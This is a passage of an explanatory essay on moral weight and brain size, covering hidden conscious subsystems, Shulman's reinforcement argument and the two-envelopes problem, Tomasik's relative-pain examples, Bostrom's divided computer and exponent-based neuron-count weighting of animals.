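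One of his arguments is that introspection evolved because it was useful, so we should expect it to have limits, as eyesight does. Another lists five places where hidden experiences might occur:

- the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons but few connections to the areas that form beliefs
- the two hemispheres, which might produce duplicate experiences
- random firing, which might cause something like radio static
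- deep sleep, which leaves little trace in memory
- constant background activity, which we might never notice because it never changes

If each of the five possibilities had an independent 10% chance of producing hidden experience, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. But they probably aren't independent. Shiller assumes that an experience doesn't depend on our beliefs about it. If an experience needs to be part of the brain's model of itself, all five could fail for that same reason. His conclusion still holds, because he claims only that we aren't justified in ruling hidden experiences out.

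He makes another parity argument for the cerebellum, which he thinks is at least as complex as the brains of simple vertebrates. But if the cerebellum feels something, that could add a hidden feeling to one person's experience instead of adding a second person, so a large amount of feeling in a brain would not by itself show that the brain contains many minds.

In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) says there is a real possibility that ordinary adults contain non-agential subjects. He defines a non-agential subject as one that exists within an organism and has morally significant experiences, but isn't responsible for at least some of the organism's voluntary actions. He thinks the existence of such subjects would matter for several ethical issues. It could clearly matter for punishment, because sending someone to prison also imprisons any such subject,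 even one that had no part in the crime.

### Whether to act on the hypothesis

Rethink Priorities wanted to know whether many hidden minds in human brains would make it better to spend money on people than on animals. Fischer and colleagues think not, partly because animals' brains would contain hidden minds as well. Under the assumptions in the last row of the earlier table, a chicken would have 177 expected subjects and a human 389 times as many, roughly the ratio of their neuron counts. They cite estimates that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens do 5,000 to 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if human and chicken welfare count equally. Even if the lowest estimate were ten times too high, the campaigns' advantage would be a factor of 500, narrowly more than the factor of about 400 by which humans would have more subjects. Fischer and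 colleagues had not checked the two more recent estimates, one of which is the lowest.

Theories that imply a human brain contains many minds also tend to imply that very small animals have minds. There are some 20 quadrillion ants, and about two million mites live on an average human body. Together, those mites have about 1% as many neurons as the person's brain. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the expected number of conscious mites on a person might be within a factor of ten of the expected number of conscious parts in the person's brain. If the parts and mites have the same number of neurons, this requires a mite to be at least ten times as likely to be conscious as a brain part. That is a reasonable assumption, because a mite has a body and a life of its own.

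This also requires the hidden minds to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences that we can predict. If we had no idea whether a punch made them better or worse off, the possible gains and losses in their welfare would cancel out in the calculation. If their feelings did follow the person's, their combined welfare could easily outweigh the person's own. Fischer and colleagues see no reason why a 10,000-neuron part should feel things millions of times less intensely than the person does. Suppose that millions of parts could feel physical pain but only the whole person could feel lonely. A stubbed toe might then be worse than years of loneliness, which suggests an error in the counting.

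Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now. They consider it very unlikely, and they think the next argument could easily change their probabilities. An opposite theory, that small brains suffer most because they have few ways to moderate their pain, would be about as hard to test. Their advice is good for millions of small pieces of brain, since no one has evidence about any particular piece. It is less persuasive for a hemisphere, but one or two extra subjects per person would hardly change a comparison between people and chickens.

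## Whether pain matters more when it changes more synapses

Even if a human brain contains only one mind, that mind's pain might matter more than an insect's because it involves much more tissue. DanielLC's comparison of the brain to a market implied this. In a newer version of the idea, how much a pain matters depends on how many of the brain's computations it adjusts.

### An elephant and a fruit fly

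In a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether a large charitable funder should spend more on animals, Carl Shulman wrote that an elephant might matter vastly more than a fruit fly, because a good or bad stimulus adjusts millions of times as many computations in the elephant's brain. He thought the idea deserved some weight, and used 1% as an example.

Suppose that on this view the elephant matters exactly a million times as much as the fly, and that on the only other view, which gets the remaining 99%, they matter equally. If the fly's value is 1 on both views, the elephant's expected value is

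0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 10,001

If the elephant's value is 1 on both views instead, the fly's expected value is

0.01 × 0.000001 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.99

The elephant is now worth about 1.01 flies, although we have changed only the unit. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. It arises here because neither view includes a way to convert its units of value into the other's.

Rethink Priorities had expressed the welfare of other species relative to a human's. Shulman objected that this choice largely determined the result in advance. If an elephant's welfare is fixed at 1, even 99% confidence in the computation view would leave a fly's at about 0.01, so a hundred flies would match an elephant. He added that the same method could make thermostat-like programs outweigh insects, and then electrons outweigh both.

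Fixing the fly's value has the opposite fault, because whichever theory proposes the biggest difference between the animals then controls the answer, however unlikely it is. Vasco Grilo, another participant, suggested a weighted geometric mean, which doesn't depend on the choice of unit:

(1,000,000)^0.01 × 1^0.99 ≈ 1.15

Shulman replied by comparing the mass of humanity with the mass of one person. If eleven measures of mass per person give a ratio of 1, and total mass gives a ratio of 8 billion, the geometric mean of all twelve is only 6.7. The method is clearly wrong there because eleven of the measures are irrelevant. Grilo answered that nobody knows which measures of welfare are irrelevant. That is true, but it also means the average depends on which theories someone happens to list.

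### Reinforcement and the feeling itself

Michael St. Jules, who had helped to assess the Conscious Subsystems hypothesis, appears to have written the main reply to the elephant comment. The reply's writer says he no longer works at Rethink Priorities, and Shulman calls him Michael. The writer put the probability that moral weight depends on reinforcement itself below 0.1%.

Shulman's argument still works with that figure. If a fly's value is fixed at 1, a 0.1% chance that an elephant matters a million times as much gives the elephant an expected value of about 1,001 flies. But St. Jules also thinks that if reinforcement did matter, its importance would probably grow very slowly with the amount. He is also sceptical of adding up value across moral theories that share no unit, which is the step that lets a tiny probability dominate the result.

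He assigns a low probability mainly because reinforcement happens unconsciously and has no immediate effect on what anyone feels. We can imagine blocking the lasting changes in someone's synapses while their toothache still hurts just as much. We can also imagine attaching an artificial neural network to the brain, so that each pain adjusts many more connections without the person noticing any difference.

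He adds that the amount of reinforcement probably differs between physical pain, anxiety, grief and joy, even when a person rates them as equally intense. If reinforcement determined how much an experience mattered, people would be systematically wrong about which of their experiences were worse.

The research on dopamine supports this objection. Because dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, they respond little or not at all to a fully predicted outcome. If harm were measured by how much the brain learns, a patient who knows exactly how much a daily change of dressings will hurt would hardly be harmed by it. Mice that got sugar water a tenth as often learned about ten times as much from each drop. If learning measured pleasure, each of the rarer drops would have been about ten times as good. That claim would need separate evidence, especially since wanting and liking can vary separately.

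Shulman offered reinforcement only as an example of something that differs by millions between brains. He later said that he wasn't talking about a tiny chance, and that he would have described his views differently than Rethink Priorities' discussions did. Counting the computations that a pain changes while it lasts, such as those that control attention and planning, would avoid the problem with predicted pain. St. Jules finds attention more plausible than reinforcement, but doubts that adding neurons that do the same job makes an animal suffer more.

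Shulman is partly concerned about future minds. He imagines an AI that controls billions of robot bodies as a single mind, and thinks it could be a moral catastrophe to give it a billionth of the weight that the same robots would get if each had a separate mind. This is a good argument against ignoring size, but it supports counting the activity of an integrated mind, which isn't the same as counting the connections that reward and punishment change.

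### Harry and Sam

Tomasik has explored a rival view, that how much a pain matters depends on how it compares with everything else the animal feels. He illustrates it with a man called Harry and a snail called Sam. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee starts sending 500 pain signals. His brain is also producing 500 signals of enjoyment, so he isn't sure whether to stop. A minute later the pain has dropped to 50 signals and he carries on. Sam is getting 5 signals of enjoyment as he moves towards an object that arouses him. An experimenter then gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once.

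| | Enjoyment signals | Pain signals | Pain divided by enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry at first | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Harry a minute later | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Sam during the shock | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Harry with every signal a tenth as strong | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |

Harry barely notices his 50 pain signals, while Sam's 50 might be among the worst pain he can remember. If absolute numbers determined how much pain matters, their pain would be equally bad.

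The last row of the table comes from Shulman's reply. If all of Harry's pleasures and pains became a tenth as intense, he could still decide what to eat and where to go, losing only the finest gradations. But he would remember his earlier experiences as stronger, richer and more morally important. Tomasik answered that this might be true, depending on how the brain stores past emotions, but that Sam would say the same if his own signals became weaker. Harry can use his memory to compare his experiences with his own earlier ones, but not with a snail's.

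Shulman's reply weakens the purely relative view. If Harry's memory is accurate, the ratio in the last column can't be the only thing that matters to him, because it stays at 0.1 while his feelings fade. But the reply provides no way to weigh one animal's signals against another's, so it can't show that 50 pain signals are as bad for a man as for a snail.

Another relative measure is the share of an animal's pain neurons that fire. In a separate discussion on the forum, a participant tested this idea by imagining that some neurons disappear. If two of five pain neurons fire, the share is 40%. Removing the three silent neurons raises the share to 100%, but the other two fire as before and send the same signals to the same cells, so it is hard to see why the pain should get worse.

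Someone else responded with a short program that calculates pain from the share of neurons firing, which requires looking up the total number of neurons. A real neuron only receives signals, and at any given moment it can't tell a silent neighbour from a missing one. This objection works against a simple share, but larger brains might still adjust for their size if neurons with more inputs became less sensitive to each input.

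### A circuit that is right or wrong about one bit

The relative view also gives strange results for very simple systems. If a system can only be in pain or not in pain, any pain is the worst thing that can happen to it. Tomasik, who traces this point to Daniel Dewey, gives a computer processor's branch predictor as a possible real example. Programs constantly reach points where they may or may not jump to a different instruction. The branch predictor is a circuit that guesses which will happen, so the processor can start on the next instructions early.

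A common design uses a two-bit counter, which can hold a whole number from 0 to 3. It predicts a jump at 2 or 3 and no jump at 0 or 1. Afterwards the counter goes up by one if the program jumped and down by one if it didn't, but stays between 0 and 3.

| Branch | Counter | Prediction | Outcome | New counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Jump | Jump | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Jump | No jump (wrong) | 2 |
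| 3 | 2 | Jump | No jump (wrong) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | No jump | No jump | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | No jump | Jump (wrong) | 1 |

The circuit changes its prediction after two mistakes in a row, so in a minimal sense it learns from its errors. A wrong prediction is also the worst result it can get on any branch. A processor that made a billion predictions a second and got 1% of them wrong would have the worst possible outcome ten million times a second. Tomasik considers a wrong prediction trivial compared with predators tearing a zebra apart while it is conscious.

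He also mentions that the circuit's goal could be described as keeping delays short. An ordinary mistake is then a small setback, and the worst outcome is an endless delay, which almost never happens. How bad a mistake is for the circuit therefore depends on how an observer describes the goal, as it did when DanielLC read the same program output in two ways. Tomasik prefers a gradual scale of moral weight to giving equal weight to all agents above some minimum level of complexity and none to the rest, because with a cutoff, a trivial difference in complexity could separate full weight from none.

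Counting adjusted computations seems to handle the branch predictor better. A mistake changes only one small number, so the predictor would get a tiny weight rather than none. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning programs, arguing that they have a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance. In 2009 he had thought they felt nothing. His 2014 paper argues that sentience comes in degrees, and that these programs perform simplified versions of operations that matter to an animal's wellbeing.

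Tomasik also describes a simple robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy. The robot broadcasts whichever reading is most unusually good or bad to the rest of its program, which uses it to adjust the robot's behaviour. This design roughly meets the criteria of the global workspace theory of consciousness, yet Tomasik considers the robot only marginally sentient. He warns that for any simple measure of sentience, someone can build a trivial system that scores well, and he recommends using several measures together.

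Counting the computations that reinforcement adjusts has the same weakness. An engineer could connect a million spare counters to the branch predictor, so that every mistake adjusted all of them. This would raise the number of adjusted computations a millionfold without changing the processor's guesses.

### Bostrom's divided computer

Spare copies of a computation could matter if they add to the amount of experience. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a computer that runs a conscious mind. Its wires and components are so thick that someone can slide an insulator down the middle of each one. This leaves two thinner computers side by side, both running the same program in the same way. Bostrom asked whether splitting the computer would double the amount of experience.

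If splitting a computer into two halves that run the same program doesn't increase the total amount of experience, each half has half as much as the original. A computer with thick wires would then have twice as much experience as one with thin wires running the same program, so the amount of experience would depend on physical size. Another writer, Almond, accepts a similar conclusion and gives more value to a mind whose hardware has more redundancy.

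Bostrom thinks the amount of experience does double. Once the insulator is in, a change in the current on one side would no longer affect the other side. This independence turns one mind into two, and the thickness of the original wires adds no experience. If only some of the components have insulators, the amount of experience may lie between that of one mind and two. Tomasik takes Bostrom's examples to suggest that even a single program can have different degrees of consciousness, depending on how reliable and independent its components are.

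On Bostrom's view, a group of neurons that always fire together adds no more experience than one neuron doing the same job. This is a reason not to count redundant neurons. But most of an elephant's extra neurons aren't exact copies of others, and we can't infer from the divided computer how much they add.

Split-brain patients raise a similar question about real brains. Suppose the operation leaves two subjects, each feeling one side of the body, and both arms go into an ice bath. A writer on the forum reports that Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on moral weight, would give each subject about 99% of the original person's capacity for welfare. On that estimate, the bath would be about 1.98 times as bad as before the operation. The writer thinks it would be about 0.99 times as bad, because each subject's experience is half as large.

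Size in this sense is different from intensity. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if the aches are equally intense. A fly might therefore feel things as intensely as a person does, even if its experience is smaller.

This seems a better reason than reinforcement to give large brains more weight, because it concerns the feeling itself. However, how much of the body a pain covers is different from how many synapses it changes, and nobody knows how to measure the size of a fly's experience.

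### How weight might grow with the brain

Most proposals for weighting animals by the size of their brains fit a simple formula:

weight = n^α

Here n is the number of neurons and α determines how quickly weight grows. The table compares a human with a cockroach, using Tomasik's ratio of 10^5 between their neuron counts. One row also uses his exponent of 2/5. The comparison assumes both animals are suffering equally badly by their own standards.

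| Rule | α | Cockroaches that match one human | Humans that match 1,000 cockroaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 10 billion | 0.0000001 |
| Linear | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Sublinear (Tomasik) | 2/5 | 100 | 10 |
| Size-neutral | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

The case for the quadratic rule is an analogy with telephone networks, whose value supposedly grows with the square of the number of users, because each user can call all the others. But a human neuron connects to about 7,000 others on average, not to all 86 billion. If that average stayed the same in larger brains, the number of connections would grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

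Linear weighting would make sense if pleasure and pain came from many small units, such as columns of cortex, and reinforcement affected each of them independently. A brain with twice as many units would then have twice as much pleasure or pain. Size-neutral weighting fits the view that an animal is a single agent, for which things go well or badly.

Another thought experiment from the forum leads to a rule in between. Suppose that engineers connect N copies of a brain to the same senses and muscles. If each copy feels as much as the original did, there is N times as much pain, and the body reacts N times too strongly. To restore normal behaviour, evolution could make each copy feel less, make the muscles respond less to each feeling, or do both. If the two adjustments are equal, each is a factor of √N, and the total pain is

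N / √N = √N

This gives an exponent of 1/2, close to Tomasik's 2/5. But the equal split is arbitrary. If the adjustment has three equal stages, with sensation, unpleasantness and response each adding a reduction by a further factor of ∛N, the total unpleasantness is ∛N. The extra brains could also evolve to do something unrelated to pain.

The philosopher William MacAskill once suggested weighting animals by the logarithm of their neural mass, but soon realised that this fitted his intuitions about insects badly. Applied to neuron counts, the logarithm would make a human with 10^11 neurons worth only 1.8 cockroaches with 10^6 each.

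Even linear weighting doesn't make insects negligible, because there are so many of them. Shulman assumed 200 million neurons for a chicken and 100,000 for an insect, so one chicken would match 2,000 insects. He thought there were probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal. If there are 200,000 for each chicken, and a 20% chance that insects can suffer, the insects outweigh the chicken by 20 to 1. People who favour square roots or logarithms often use them to compare farmed animals with one another, but those rules give insects even more weight.

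Giving large brains more weight doesn't necessarily favour spending on people either. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, a later forum post comparing animal welfare with global health, quotes Shulman's comment to show that he still favours extra spending on animals because so few donors support it. Hamish McDoodles, who prefers neuron counts to Rethink Priorities' method, agreed that animal charities do about ten times better than global health charities even when neuron counts are used.

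### Objections to counting neurons

A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so if welfare is weighted in proportion to neuron count, one unit of human welfare is worth 390 units of chicken welfare. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Shriver illustrates this with a choice between raising the welfare of ten people or of 5,000 chickens by two points each. The people would gain 20 units, and the chickens would gain 10,000 divided by 390, or 25.6. Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82 and concludes that the people should come first, but the correct total favors the chickens under this weighting.

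Shriver's argument against neuron counts doesn't depend on this sum. He imagines a small network in which a chain of five neurons replaces one direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always makes the next one fire, so the network responds to every input as it did before. The network now has 62.5% more neurons, but he finds it implausible that its moral weight increases by the same proportion.

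He accepts that real brains tend to eliminate neurons like these. The example also isn't a direct objection to Shulman's idea, because the chain always passes on its signal, leaving nothing for rewards or punishments to adjust. The spare counters in the branch predictor are a closer equivalent, since every mistake changes them.

Shriver also points out that the same neuron could belong to a circuit for pain, a circuit for pleasure or neither. Adding a neuron therefore doesn't by itself make suffering more likely than enjoyment. This is a good objection to the idea that each neuron has some welfare of its own, but extra neurons could still increase an animal's capacity for both pain and pleasure.

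Studies of people provide little support for a simple link between neurons and feeling. In one study, people with a thicker touch area in the cortex were more sensitive to painful heat and cold. But chronic pain more often goes with reduced volume in brain areas involved in pain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained a computer program to tell from a brain scan whether someone was in acute physical pain, with more than 90% accuracy. The program relied on decreased activity in some areas as well as increased activity in others. These studies can't rule out an effect across species, because human brains differ much less in size from each other than from a fly's brain.

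Extra neurons might let an animal distinguish more levels of pain without making its worst pain any worse. If one animal has ten levels and another has a hundred, the hundred levels could divide the same range of intensity more finely, or they could extend it. Shriver, who takes this distinction from the philosopher Henry Shevlin, sees no particular reason to assume that the range gets wider.

Some people argue that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals have more moral weight. Rethink Priorities doubts both claims. The speed of neurons and the distances between them also affect how much a brain can process, and bees can behave flexibly with very few neurons. Most people also don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even make pain easier to bear, since a person can think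 about when it will end. In the elephant discussion, a reply on the organisation's behalf made the related point that intelligent animals may need less intense pains and pleasures because they have other ways to work out what is good for them.

Rethink Priorities would still use neuron counts as one measure among several, along with tests of abilities such as trace conditioning and reversal learning. A commenter who wanted governments to include animals in cost-benefit analyses objected that results from such tests aren't available for a wide variety of species, whereas estimated neuron counts are easy to find for almost any animal. That is a fair reason to keep using the counts for now, but an economist comparing a human with a cockroach would still have to choose α, and using linear rather than size-neutral weighting changes the answer by a factor of 100,000.
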